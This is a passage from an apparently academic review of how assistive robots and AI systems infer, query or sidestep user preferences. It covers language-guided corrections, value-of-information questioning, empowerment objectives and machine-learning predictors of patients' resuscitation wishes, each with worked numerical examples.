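The push also moved the arm off the direct route to his plate, reducing a "directness" feature by 1. If the robot learned only from the push, with Λ again equal to 2, it would lower the weight on directness by 0.5, as though he disliked direct routes. Since he did not mention the route, the language model might set Λ to 100 without confidently suggesting any change to the weight. The weight then falls by only about 0.01.

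Abi Nader and colleagues first tested QuickLAP on simulated users. On a simulated road with a traffic cone and a puddle, the error in the learned weights was 0.59 with corrections alone and 0.08 with QuickLAP. Using language only to identify the relevant features gave an error of 0.30. Slightly more than half of the improvement came from knowing which features the user meant, and the rest came from the language model's suggestions about how far to change their weights.

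The researchers then asked 15 people without specialist experience to correct a simulated car using a steering wheel and speech. They showed each person the driving style to teach, so they could measure how accurately the system learned it. QuickLAP learned it more accurately than a version that used only corrections or one that used only the language model's suggestions. Participants also preferred QuickLAP overall. They found it more understandable and collaborative than the version that used only corrections, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

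In the simulations, the suggestions alone worked about as well as the full method. The corrections made a significant difference only when real people were speaking, probably because scripted remarks are easier to interpret than spontaneous ones.

When the words are vague, the formula makes the robot rely more on the push, but a person with a tremor and slurred speech may be unable to give a clear signal of either kind. The formula also has no β for how reliable a particular user's pushes are. A designer could add one by multiplying ΔΦ by β, so that an unsteady push would have less effect.

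The language model is also given the push's effect before it interprets the words, so the push can influence the result twice, much as a resident's answers count twice when they have already shaped a carer's opinion. Abi Nader and colleagues found that the language model performed worse without this information, so leaving it out is not an easy solution.

### Learning from what people do alone

A clearly heard request, such as "help me with the laundry", may still not identify a task (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026). The robot in their paper, *PARAssist*, compares the tasks a person does alone with the tasks they have asked it to do. A vision-language model rates each task on 15 demands, such as strength, bending and reaching overhead. A simple statistical model then estimates how likely the person is to want help with a task that has those demands. The robot multiplies this estimate by a score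 for each possible task's relevance to the situation.

In each staged scenario, the person had previously asked for help with either reaching high, bending or lifting heavy things. When the person then made the same laundry request, the robot suggested moving clothes from the top of the dryer after reaching requests, picking up a sock from the floor after bending requests, and fetching the detergent after lifting requests. At least one of its top two suggestions fitted both the person's habits and the laundry task in 29 of 30 trials. Without the estimate of what the person wanted help with, neither suggestion involved reaching in 7 of the 10 reaching trials, and neither involved lifting in 6 of the 10 lifting trials. Aliasghari and Nejat have yet to run a user study, and generating the suggestions took about a minute.

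This approach gives the robot a prior based on the user's own behaviour without asking anything of them, but it assumes that people do tasks alone because they prefer to. Someone might put away their own dishes because asking for help is more tiring, and the robot would learn not to help. A person who can do almost nothing alone would also give the robot little to compare.

### When a question is worth asking

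The robot could ask which task the person means, but a question takes effort to answer and may not change what the robot does. The *value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from asking or observing before acting. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, use it to decide when an assistant should ask:

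1. A language model proposes several preference profiles that the user might have and scores how well each fits the conversation so far. The scores become probabilities.
2. The model proposes several questions.
3. For each question, it forecasts the answer that a user with each profile would give. It updates the probabilities on that answer and estimates the reward from the action it would then take.
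4. It averages these rewards over the profiles and subtracts the cost of the question and answer to the user. It asks the best question only if the result is higher than the expected reward from acting immediately.

Suppose a robot is making coffee and considers two profiles. It thinks there is a 60% chance the user wants oat milk and a 40% chance they want dairy. The right milk gives a reward of 1 and the wrong milk 0. If the robot acts immediately, it uses oat milk and expects a reward of 0.6. If it asks and the user always answers correctly, it expects a reward of 1, so the question is worth 0.4.

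If the user answers correctly only 80% of the time, they say "oat" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and oat milk is then 86% likely to be right. They say "dairy" with probability 0.44, and dairy milk is then 73% likely to be right. The expected reward is 0.56 × 0.86 + 0.44 × 0.73 = 0.8, so the question is worth only 0.2.

With two options and equal stakes, the expected reward after asking is always the larger of the robot's initial confidence in its best guess and the reliability of the user's answers. The table assumes a penalty of 0.15 for asking. Its last column shows what happens if the robot wrongly assumes that every answer is correct, and so always asks and does what the user says.

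| Reliability of answers | Value of the question | Worth asking? | Reward, minus cost, if the robot trusts every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 | Yes | 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.3 | Yes | 0.75 |
| 80% | 0.2 | Yes | 0.65 |
| 70% | 0.1 | No | 0.55 |
| 60% | 0 | No | 0.45 |

When answers are less than 75% reliable, a robot that treats every answer as correct does worse than the 0.6 it could get without asking.

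A question that is useless by itself may still help as part of a series. If answers are 60% reliable, no single answer can change the robot's choice, but two independent answers of "dairy" can. Planning to ask twice raises the expected reward from 0.6 to about 0.65. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' method looks only one question ahead, which they acknowledge as a limitation, so it would never ask the first question. Users whose answers are unreliable have the greatest need for several questions, as long as the questions do not tire them out or produce the same error each time.

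The method differs from the common approach of asking the question that would most reduce uncertainty. If the kitchen has only oat milk, asking which milk the user prefers could remove a lot of uncertainty without changing what the robot does. In a test on ambiguous factual questions, versions of the assistant that aimed to reduce uncertainty gave answers of similar quality but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

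Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also allow for users who can correct the assistant after it acts. If corrections take little effort, acting first can be the quickest way to find out what the user wants. This works when the mistake is a badly worded answer, less well when it is a drink the user has to send back, and poorly when the user struggles to object.

### Making breakfast for sixteen invented people

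*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for assistants that have to discover what a user wants while doing household tasks. The assistant prepares breakfast in a text-based simulation of a home. The benchmark has eight tasks, such as making an omelette, and 16 invented users. Each user has about 14 preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks before food, and five or six of them apply to a typical task. A language model plays the user and answers the assistant's questions from the list of preferences, and software checks which preferences the finished breakfast satisfies.

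The table combines Patel and colleagues' results with later results from Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, who used the same language model, Llama 3.1 70B. All the figures are for users who did not appear in the assistant's training data or in the examples it received.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Untrained, free to ask | 34.3% | 2.3 |
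| Trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| Value of information, without examples of other users | 49.5% | About 2 |
| Value of information, with examples of other users | 56.0% | About 2 |
| Receives all the preferences at the start | 65.5% | 0 |

Even the assistant that knew every preference failed to satisfy a third of them, because it made mistakes such as toasting the bread without buttering it. A stronger language model might make fewer of these mistakes. The assistant that asked before every action sometimes asked about things it could have checked itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat.

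Patel and colleagues trained their assistant to imitate a teacher model that had access to the user's preferences. When the two chose different actions, the assistant proposed a question that might have helped it predict the teacher's choice. The researchers kept the question for training if including it made the assistant more likely to choose the teacher's action. An assistant trained without this step asked only roughly one question per task and satisfied 16.5% of preferences, which was worse than never asking. The teacher didn't need to ask questions, so an assistant that only copied it learned to act without finding out what the user wanted.

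The value-of-information assistant did about as well as the one that asked before every action, while asking about a tenth as many questions. Showing it the preferences of 12 other users improved its score for new users by 6.5 percentage points. This gain came from a better prior, since the examples contained nothing about the new user. The gain may be smaller for real users, because the same research team wrote all 16 lists of preferences and real people may have less in common.

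Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the penalty for asking a question at only 0.0005, on a scale where satisfying every preference is worth 1. For someone who finds speaking exhausting, the right penalty could be hundreds of times higher. A designer would need to estimate it for each user, because it affects how often the robot asks.

The greatest weakness of these results is that the simulated users answer clearly. The language model simulating them is given the list of preferences, and its answers are not affected by misunderstanding, fatigue or a habit of repeating the last option offered. The benchmark therefore shows how well an assistant chooses questions for someone who can answer them, but not whether answers from a person with dementia or a severe communication disability would be useful.

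When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on ambiguous factual questions, human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases. The method also tolerated an inattentive simulated user, but inattention is only one kind of unreliability, and the researchers name testing with real users as an important next step. A useful intermediate test would make the simulated users in ADAPT give wrong answers at known rates, or always choose the last option mentioned. For real users, designers could estimate reliability by asking questions whose answers the designers already know, as Jain did by giving people known targets for a robot arm.

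### When to let the user decide

A robot that asks still makes the final decision and can ignore an answer it considers unreliable. If it defers, the user decides. In the coffee example, the expected reward from deferring equals the user's reliability, whereas the expected reward from asking never falls below the robot's own confidence. A robot that is 60% sure of its choice should therefore defer to anyone who is right more than 60% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should defer only to someone who is right more than 99% of the time.

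The same logic explains why, in Benavoli and colleagues' model, a robot with no uncertainty never defers to a person who makes mistakes. If communication carries any penalty, the robot does not defer even to a person who never makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people who each revealed their values through 30 error-prone choices. A robot that kept only its best guess never deferred. Robots that tracked their uncertainty made much the same decisions with rough estimates as with more exact ones.

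This makes an overconfident language model a risky source of priors. If it assigns a 99% probability to what most people would want, the robot has little reason to ask or defer, and users with unusual preferences lose the most. The profiles in the value-of-information method carry a similar risk. If the language model leaves a preference out of the profiles, the method can't account for it when deciding whether a question is worth asking.

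Users who are torn between two options could lose control for a different reason. Suppose a resident can bathe with a carer's help, which is safer, or shower alone, which is more private. She values both safety and privacy and has no settled way to trade one against the other. If her choice varies from day to day, a robot that treats this as unreliability will defer to her less, although she has made no mistake.

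Benavoli and colleagues address this by letting people choose more than one option and by learning several reward functions at once, such as one for safety and one for privacy. In one version, an option is acceptable if it is the best available on at least one of these functions. From 100 simulated choices of this kind, their software recovered two separate reward functions. With this method, the resident could answer "either" without the robot counting it as an error.

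People may also be unable to choose because two options seem too similar to tell apart. In Benavoli and colleagues' model of this case, deferring has a range of possible values because the person has not picked an option. Under a cautious rule, the robot defers only if the lowest value is at least as good as what it could achieve by itself. Under a permissive rule, it defers if the highest value is at least that good. The person's choices do not show which rule is right, so the designer has to pick one. Someone who often cannot tell the options apart will keep more control under the permissive rule.

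## Helping without inferring preferences

A robot that does not know which drink somebody wants can ask or defer, or it can put both drinks within reach and let them choose. Some researchers think assistants should generally work this way, increasing what users can bring about instead of guessing what they value. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the example of a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person to wherever it thought they were going, or it could move the objects aside and let them walk.

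Helping without inferring preferences looks attractive after Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because an assistant that doesn't infer a reward function doesn't have to decide which of a person's actions were mistakes. This approach also avoids optimising for users' short-term satisfaction, which *Who's in Charge?* warns may undermine their long-term empowerment.

### Measuring influence at a door

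*Empowerment* measures how much a person's actions influence what happens next. With A for the person's actions over some period and S for the state of the world at the end of it:

Empowerment = largest possible value of I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the final state, in bits. H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once an observer knows what the person did. The difference, called mutual information, is how much the observer learns about the final state from the person's actions. "Largest possible" means the maximum over all probability distributions over the person's actions.

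Suppose a resident can push a door or leave it shut. If the door works and she does each half the time, an observer starts with one bit of uncertainty about whether it is open and has none after learning what she did. Her empowerment is the difference, 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the door is stuck, it stays shut whatever she does, so the observer has no uncertainty before or after, and her empowerment is zero. An assistant that maximised empowerment would free the door without knowing whether she wanted to go out.

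More recent work uses *effective empowerment*, which is the mutual information for what the person actually does.

| Door | What the resident does | Empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Pushes half the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Works | Pushes one time in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |
| Works | Never pushes | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Opens on half of all pushes | Pushes half the time | 0.32 bits | 0.31 bits |
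| Stuck | Anything | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Effective empowerment is easier to estimate because the system only needs to observe the person's behavior. But this measure does not distinguish a resident who could open the door but never does from one who cannot open it.

### Moving blocks and landing a spacecraft

Du and colleagues compared empowerment with goal inference in a simulated grid, where a person stood in the middle with a block on each side that only an assistant could move. Over 100 trials, an assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates always succeeded if one of them was correct, and the person needed 2.6 steps on average. The success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was correct, and to 50% when every square was a candidate. With an assistant that maximised empowerment, the person always reached the goal but took 4.8 steps.

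Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so it never corrected the mistake.

The researchers also asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander with a software copilot. Adding an empowerment bonus to the copilot's training raised successful landings from 17% to 33%. Players rated their control higher with the bonus, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The bonus only roughly approximated empowerment, by measuring how widely the lander's final position varied over ten random continuations. The copilot was rewarded mainly for landing at the right site, although it was not given the site's location. The study therefore tests empowerment as a supplement to a known aim.

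When the bonus was too large, the copilot kept the craft hovering instead of letting it land. This follows from the measure, since a pilot who has landed no longer influences where the craft goes.

### Learning which actions matter

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, argue that simulating random continuations becomes impractical in complex settings. Their assistant instead learns from experience to maximise effective empowerment over time:

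E = expected sum over t of γ^t × I(person's action at time t; later state | current state)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the assistant looks. The later state comes after a random delay, which averages about ten steps if γ is 0.9. The method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), repeats four steps:

1. The assistant acts alongside the person and records each situation, both of their actions and what happened later.
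2. Neural networks learn numerical summaries of the situation with both actions, the situation with only the assistant's action, and the later state. Training makes the first two summaries match the state that really followed better than they match states from other moments.
3. The assistant subtracts the match without the person's action from the match with it. This estimates the logarithm of P(later state | situation, person's action) / P(later state | situation), up to a constant.
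4. Reinforcement learning uses this difference as the assistant's reward, so the assistant learns to create situations in which the person's actions matter.

If the resident pushes a working door half the time, knowing that she pushed raises the probability that it is open from 0.5 to 1. This ratio of 2 gives a reward of one bit. A stuck door is certain to be shut with or without that knowledge, so the reward is zero.

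The system never estimates a reward function, but it must observe the person's actions and learn by trial and error in their presence. Myers and colleagues list both requirements as limitations. Both could be serious for a user whose only actions are faint movements, because the system would first have to recognise which movements were actions.

### When influence leads to reward

More influence is useful only if it helps people to get what they want. Myers and colleagues prove a connection, with J for the person's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1:

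√E ≤ (β / e) × J

The proof that high empowerment guarantees some reward assumes that the person follows a Boltzmann model and can eventually reach every state, and that the assistant looks far enough ahead. It also assumes that the person's reward function comes from a uniform distribution, so no state is more likely to be valuable than any other. Myers and colleagues call this "our prior" and add that other distributions would require a correction favouring the states people are more likely to value.

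J is an average over everything the person might want, so the theorem does not guarantee anything about what this particular person wants. It also gives only a lower bound, and an action that reduces someone's empowerment may still increase their reward.

The experiments used simulated people. In Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, ESR eventually did as well as the earlier empowerment method but learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better, while the earlier method did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Myers and colleagues then tested ESR in Overcooked, a game about preparing dishes together, with a simulated cook trained by imitation. The table gives average rewards:

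| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. Its advantage over reward inference is less informative, because reward inference was no better than random in two kitchens and only slightly better in the third. The results show that ESR works in these games, but not that it would beat a good method of inferring preferences.

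### The prior that remains

An empowerment assistant can run without an explicit preference prior, but its designer still has to decide which outcomes count as different. Suppose a resident can only have tea, and her cluttered table has only one place for her cup. The assistant has time either to add coffee to the menu or to clear the table, which would give her eight places for the cup. If the system records both the drink and the cup's position, adding coffee gives her 1 bit of influence and clearing the table gives her 3, so the assistant would clear the table. If the system records only the drink, the assistant would add coffee.

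How far ahead the system looks also matters. If the resident takes ten minutes to walk to the garden, a system that looks only five minutes ahead assigns no benefit to unlocking the garden door.

Empowerment also includes outcomes the user would never want, so access to a scalding drink can count as much as access to a pleasant one. Myers and colleagues reply that effective empowerment reflects people's current behaviour, so it helps them reach the states they want instead of all possible states. But this treats behaviour as evidence of what matters to the person. The resident who always reaches right would have no effective empowerment with both drinks in front of her, because her action never varies. Her behaviour still cannot show whether she is stuck in a habit or content with it.

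*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to coding assistants. The assistant learns to complete text that a language model can easily predict, and to stop where the person has a real choice to make. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to an untrained assistant with a limit on the length of its suggestions. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant. Its suggestions were also about half as long, which may partly explain the preference.

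This assistant does have a prior, in the language model's predictions about what people write. A care robot built the same way might add milk to every cup of tea because most people take it, and residents who don't would lose the chance to decide for themselves.

People also sometimes want things that reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can no longer travel as freely, and they say assistants should not discourage such choices. They describe this conflict as perhaps the main risk of maximising empowerment. Du and colleagues propose combining empowerment with goal inference, which would bring back a preference prior but let the assistant help someone settle on one option.

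### Bringing a drink or moving the drinks within reach

The two approaches can lead to different actions. Suppose tea and coffee are on a counter that a resident cannot reach, and a robot estimates an 80% chance that she wants tea. It can bring her the tea or move both drinks within reach. The right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the robot records only which drink she gets, bringing the tea gives her no influence over the outcome, while moving both drinks gives her up to one bit of influence.

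| Resident | Expected reward if the robot brings tea | If it moves both drinks | Preference inference recommends | Empowerment recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the drink she wants 90% of the time | 0.8 | 0.9 | Moving both | Moving both |
| The same, but reaching costs her 0.15 in effort | 0.8 | 0.75 | Bringing tea | Moving both |
| Takes the drink she wants 60% of the time | 0.8 | 0.6 | Bringing tea | Moving both |
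| Cannot reach out, but can drink through a straw | 0.8 | 0 | Bringing tea | Neither |

The case for moving the drinks is strongest when the prior is wrong. If the 80% figure came from other residents and this resident wants coffee, the robot will guess wrong every time. If it moves the drinks instead, she will get coffee whenever she picks correctly. Empowerment therefore protects people with unusual tastes, but it helps less when they cannot choose reliably.

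For the resident who cannot reach out, neither action increases her influence, so the measure gives the robot no reason to bring her anything. The robot would score higher by giving her a new way to act. If she can blink and the robot brings whichever drink her blink indicates, she has one bit of influence.

Mistakes can even look like influence. A resident who always wants tea and always takes it has zero effective empowerment, because her action never varies. If her hand goes to the wrong cup one time in ten, her effective empowerment rises to 0.47 bits, and at four times in ten it reaches 0.97 bits. A robot that maximised effective empowerment would therefore have a reason not to steady her hand.

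The measure also does not depend on whether people understand their controls. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that randomly rearranging the keys of an assistive device does not change how much information the user's commands carry about the next state. But the user may no longer be able to get anywhere they want to go, and someone with memory loss may never learn the new layout.

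Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, make a related criticism. They argue that a robot maximising the original measure would overwhelm people with options, see no reason to ask for confirmation and ignore social norms. They propose measuring the goals a person could achieve:

Power = log₂ of the sum of C(g)^ζ over every possible goal g

C(g) is the probability that the person would achieve g if they wanted it, allowing for their mistakes and discounted for delay. The parameter ζ, which must be above 1, sets how strongly the measure favours reliable success. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2.

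This accounts for mistakes, but it can also remove choices. If only one drink is within reach and the resident is sure to get it, her power is log₂ 1 = 0. With two drinks, each of which she gets 90% of the time when she wants it, her power is log₂(2 × 0.9²) = 0.7 bits. At 60%, it falls to −0.47 bits, so the robot would offer only one drink. It would have no reason to choose tea, because it does not estimate what she wants. If the designer had set ζ to 1.2 instead of 2, the robot would offer both drinks, so whether an unreliable user gets a choice can depend on this setting.

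The measure also needs a response model, which predicts what people would do to pursue each goal. Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), warns that a convenient but inaccurate model could lead to "wishful thinking". For example, a robot that overestimated the resident's reach could leave the drinks on the counter and wrongly count them as available. The paper also calls for tests with real people.

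Heitzig and Potham also describe an intermediate approach, in which the robot weights each goal by the probability that the person has it and updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. Their original formula gives every goal the same weight, much like a uniform prior that no evidence can change.

### Other people in the room

Increasing one person's influence can reduce someone else's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated an assistant that helped one user while a bystander pursued their own goals in the same small grid. They counted the bystander as disempowered if they had less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

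| What the assistant could do | Layouts with a disempowered bystander, if it maximised the user's empowerment | If it inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two methods differed significantly only for the two most capable assistants. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander because it treated their movements as interference. The empowerment assistant already expected the bystander to move at random, so it had less reason to stop them. It could still do harm by neglect. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them did nothing for the user.

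An assistant can instead maximise the combined empowerment of both people. In the 106 layouts where the ordinary empowerment assistant had disempowered the bystander, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly. The researchers weighted the two people equally and acknowledged that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise.

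Heitzig and Potham make that choice explicit with a parameter, ξ, that sets how strongly the robot protects whoever has the least power. If ξ is 2 and everyone starts with one bit of power, no gain for three people can justify reducing a fourth person's power to zero. In a shared lounge, the robot could not take away a resident's only choice, between two drinks, to give three others a longer menu. If four others benefited, a large enough gain could justify it.

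## Predicting a patient's wishes from survey data

An unconscious patient cannot answer a question, choose between two drinks or benefit from having more options. If the patient left no advance directive, doctors and relatives have to decide based mainly on what they already believe about that person. A *patient preference predictor* (PPP) is a statistical model that supplies such a belief by using data about other people to predict what the patient would choose.

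### Rid and Wendler's proposal

The idea goes back to 2007, but Annette Rid and David Wendler made the first formal proposal in *Use of a Patient Preference Predictor to Help Make Medical Decisions* (2014). They argued that surrogates often fail to choose the treatment the patient would have wanted, and find the task very stressful. Discussing the decision with a doctor helps, but it doesn't give either of them a way to find out what the patient wanted.

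A PPP would form a preference prior entirely from other people's answers to the large survey of hypothetical treatment choices mentioned earlier. Funer and Hempeler explain that respondents would also report details such as age and religion, their physical, psychological and social circumstances, their general values and any relevant experiences. If 70% of the respondents who resemble an 84-year-old widower would refuse resuscitation, the model gives a 70% probability that he would refuse it.

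Rid and Wendler suggested three ways to use the prediction. Suppose the widower's daughter believes that he would want resuscitation:

- **Discussion aid.** The doctor tells her about the 70% figure, and she takes it into account as she sees fit.
- **Weak default.** The hospital follows the prediction unless she objects, and her objection is enough to overturn it.
- **Strong default.** The hospital follows the prediction unless there is a compelling reason to think that it conflicts with her father's values. A recent conversation in which he asked for resuscitation might count, but a feeling that he would want it might not.

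The more weight the prediction is given, the more evidence it takes to overturn it. How much weight it deserves depends on whether it matches the patient's wishes more accurately than the daughter's judgment does.

### How often relatives are wrong

To measure a surrogate's accuracy, researchers ask a person who still has capacity what they would want in a hypothetical situation, ask the surrogate to guess the answer, and compare the two. A systematic review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006) covered studies from 1966 to 2005. Surrogates were wrong about 32% of the time, according to *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025). They often assumed the patient shared their own preferences, though they may still have predicted better than physicians. Talking about the subject beforehand made surrogates less likely to say they did not know, but the evidence on whether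 it made them more accurate is mixed.

Meier and colleagues studied 667 people aged 50 or over in Switzerland whose partners were in the same survey. When asked whether their partner would want resuscitation after a cardiac or respiratory arrest, 27.3% were wrong. They did better when asked whether their partner would refuse life-prolonging treatment if doctors thought the partner was unlikely to regain capacity. On that question, 81.3% were right, 8.4% were wrong and the rest had no idea.

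The partners were right 81.3% of the time, but 94.6% of participants would refuse the treatment, so a stranger who always answered "refuse" would have beaten the partners by 13 percentage points. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from always giving the more common answer.

### The first machine-learning version

Starke and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built what they describe as the first PPP to use machine learning. They used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe, and predicted whether each person would want resuscitation. They trained three models:

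- The demographic model used facts such as age, sex, marital status and whether the person had children.
- The clinical model added information that a hospital might have on file, such as illnesses, smoking and vaccinations.
- The personalised model added answers about the person's values and character, such as how important it was to them not to die alone, how often they prayed and how lonely they were.

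The researchers tested each model by fivefold cross-validation. They trained it on four fifths of the participants and used it to predict the answers of the rest, repeating this until they had predictions for everyone. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. All three models were more accurate than the participants' partners.

In *When Algorithms Know Your End-Of-Life Wishes Better Than Loved Ones*, an episode of the podcast Code & Cure, the hosts, an AI researcher and an emergency doctor, said the partners were around 58% accurate, the demographic model above 60% and the personalised model above 70%. These figures are approximate because the hosts gave them in conversation.

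To judge the models, we also need to know how often a person would be right by always answering "yes, resuscitate". Other analyses of the same survey suggest a range, since the share of people who wanted resuscitation was 58.6% in *Older adults’ medical preferences for the end of life*, 63.3% among Meier and colleagues' couples, and 65.2% in Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023), *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*.

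| Method | Correct about resuscitation |
|---|---|
| Partners, if "no idea" counts as wrong | About 58% |
| Always answering "yes" | 59–65% |
| Demographic model | Above 60% |
| Partners who gave an answer | About 68% |
| Best model | 70.6% |

The fourth row is an estimate. If 58% of partners were right and, as among Meier and colleagues' couples, about 27% were wrong, the remaining 15% must have said they had no idea. Of the partners who did answer, 68% (58 out of every 85) were right, the same share as in the systematic review.

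Even a rule that ignored the patient completely would probably have beaten the partners. The best model scored about 5 to 12 points higher than that rule. It was only two or three points better than partners who were willing to answer, so much of its lead over partners as a whole may come from always making a prediction, when some partners answered "no idea". If that is right, a PPP would help most when a patient has no surrogate, or has one who does not know what the patient wanted.

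The benefit of adding individual data is less clear. "Above 60%" could mean 61% or 69%, so the personalised model's gain over the demographic one could be ten points or almost nothing. The podcast's hosts also report that demographic facts were the strongest predictors, ahead of medical history and personal values.

The personalised model also has a practical problem. An unconscious patient cannot say how important it is to them not to die alone, so somebody must have asked earlier. Whoever asked could have asked about resuscitation at the same time, making the prediction unnecessary. The demographic model avoids this problem because hospitals already know most patients' age and sex.

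### When the predictor and the relative disagree

Suppose a predictor is right 70% of the time and a surrogate 68% of the time, they make their mistakes independently, and the two possible answers are equally common. The predictor multiplies the odds of the answer it gives by 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33, and the surrogate by 0.68 / 0.32 = 2.13. If they agree, the odds that they are right are 2.33 × 2.13, or about 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. If they disagree, the odds in favour of the predictor are 2.33 / 2.13, or about 1.1 to 1, a probability of only 52%.

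The surrogate and the predictor would agree in 57% of cases. A doctor who followed the predictor whenever they disagreed would be right 70% of the time, the same as the predictor alone, so consulting the surrogate as well would not increase the number of correct decisions. But it would show the doctor the 43% of cases where either answer is about equally likely to be right, and where it is most worth phoning another relative or looking for an old letter.

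Agreement between the predictor and the surrogate can also justify a decision that neither could justify alone. Suppose that withholding resuscitation from someone who wanted it does 10 units of harm, and resuscitating someone who would have refused does 3. The doctor should withhold it only if the probability that the patient would refuse is above 10 / 13, or 77%. That probability is 70% based on the predictor alone and 68% based on the surrogate alone, both too low, but it rises to 83% when both predict refusal.

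The 83% figure depends heavily on independence, which is unlikely to hold. A man whose views are unusual for his age and background will mislead the predictor, and he may also mislead a wife who assumes that he thinks like everybody else they know. The table compares independent mistakes with mistakes that overlap:

| | Both wrong | They agree | Shared answer is right | Predictor is right when they disagree |
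|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 10% of patients | 57% of cases | 83% | 52% |
| Overlapping mistakes | 20% of patients | 78% of cases | 74% | 55% |

With overlapping mistakes, agreement is more common but less informative, and 74% is no longer enough to withhold resuscitation.

The assumption that both answers are equally common matters too. Suppose 63% of patients want resuscitation, and each source is equally accurate for patients who want it and patients who don't. Even if the sources' mistakes are independent, they are right 89% of the time when they agree on "resuscitate" but only 74% of the time when they agree on "withhold". In this case, the rarer and less reliable answer also does more harm if it is wrong.

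If surrogates object whenever they disagree with the prediction, a weak default always produces the surrogate's answer, which is right 68% of the time. If no objection counts as compelling, a strong default always produces the prediction, which is right 70% of the time. This difference is too small to justify overruling families.

A weak default could do better than either figure if surrogates objected only when they had good grounds. Suppose half of them know the patient's wishes well and are right 80% of the time, while the other half are right 56% of the time, for an average of 68%. If only the first half insist on their own answer and the other half accept the default, 75% of decisions are right.

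Surrogates seem to have some idea of how much they know. In Meier and colleagues' study of couples, people who said they knew their partner's medical wishes "very well" scored about half a point higher, out of three, than those who said they did not know them well. Part of this gap may arise because unsure partners chose "no idea". But more than 80% said they knew these wishes rather well or very well, so most surrogates would probably feel entitled to object.

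An average accuracy of 70% also doesn't show how accuracy varies between predictions. A predictor that was right 90% of the time for half of its patients and 50% of the time for the other half would have the same average as one that was right 70% of the time for everyone. The first predictor would be much more useful if it gave the probability that each answer was right, because doctors would know when to ignore it.

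### Answers that rest on a false belief

Starke and colleagues' model predicts people's questionnaire answers, but many of those people misunderstand what they are choosing. In Switzerland, fewer than 8% of 70-year-olds who receive resuscitation outside a hospital survive to leave hospital. Meier and colleagues analysed the answers of 1,469 people aged 58 or over in the 2023 paper. Only 9.3% chose the correct range for the survival rate, 0–25%, and the rest chose a higher one.

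People who chose the correct range were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjustment for age, education, health and other characteristics. If the false belief caused all of this difference, correcting it for everyone would reduce the share who want resuscitation from 65% to about 49%, and the more common answer would change from yes to no. In that case, a model that predicted every questionnaire answer correctly would still be wrong about what roughly one in six people would want if they knew the facts.

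The survey cannot show that the belief caused the choice. People who want resuscitation may prefer to think that it works, and those who know the odds may have watched somebody undergo it. But Meier and colleagues cite earlier studies in which researchers told patients the chance of survival before asking what they wanted, and most then refused. Because those researchers changed what the patients knew, their results are better evidence that the belief affects the choice.

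Factors other than knowledge also influence these preferences. In *Misconceptions and do-not-resuscitate preferences of healthcare professionals commonly involved in cardiopulmonary resuscitations*, 54.6% of the professionals would refuse resuscitation for themselves. Two groups estimated survival outside hospital equally well, with 61.7% correct in each, but 63.8% of one group would refuse resuscitation, compared with 49.4% of the other.

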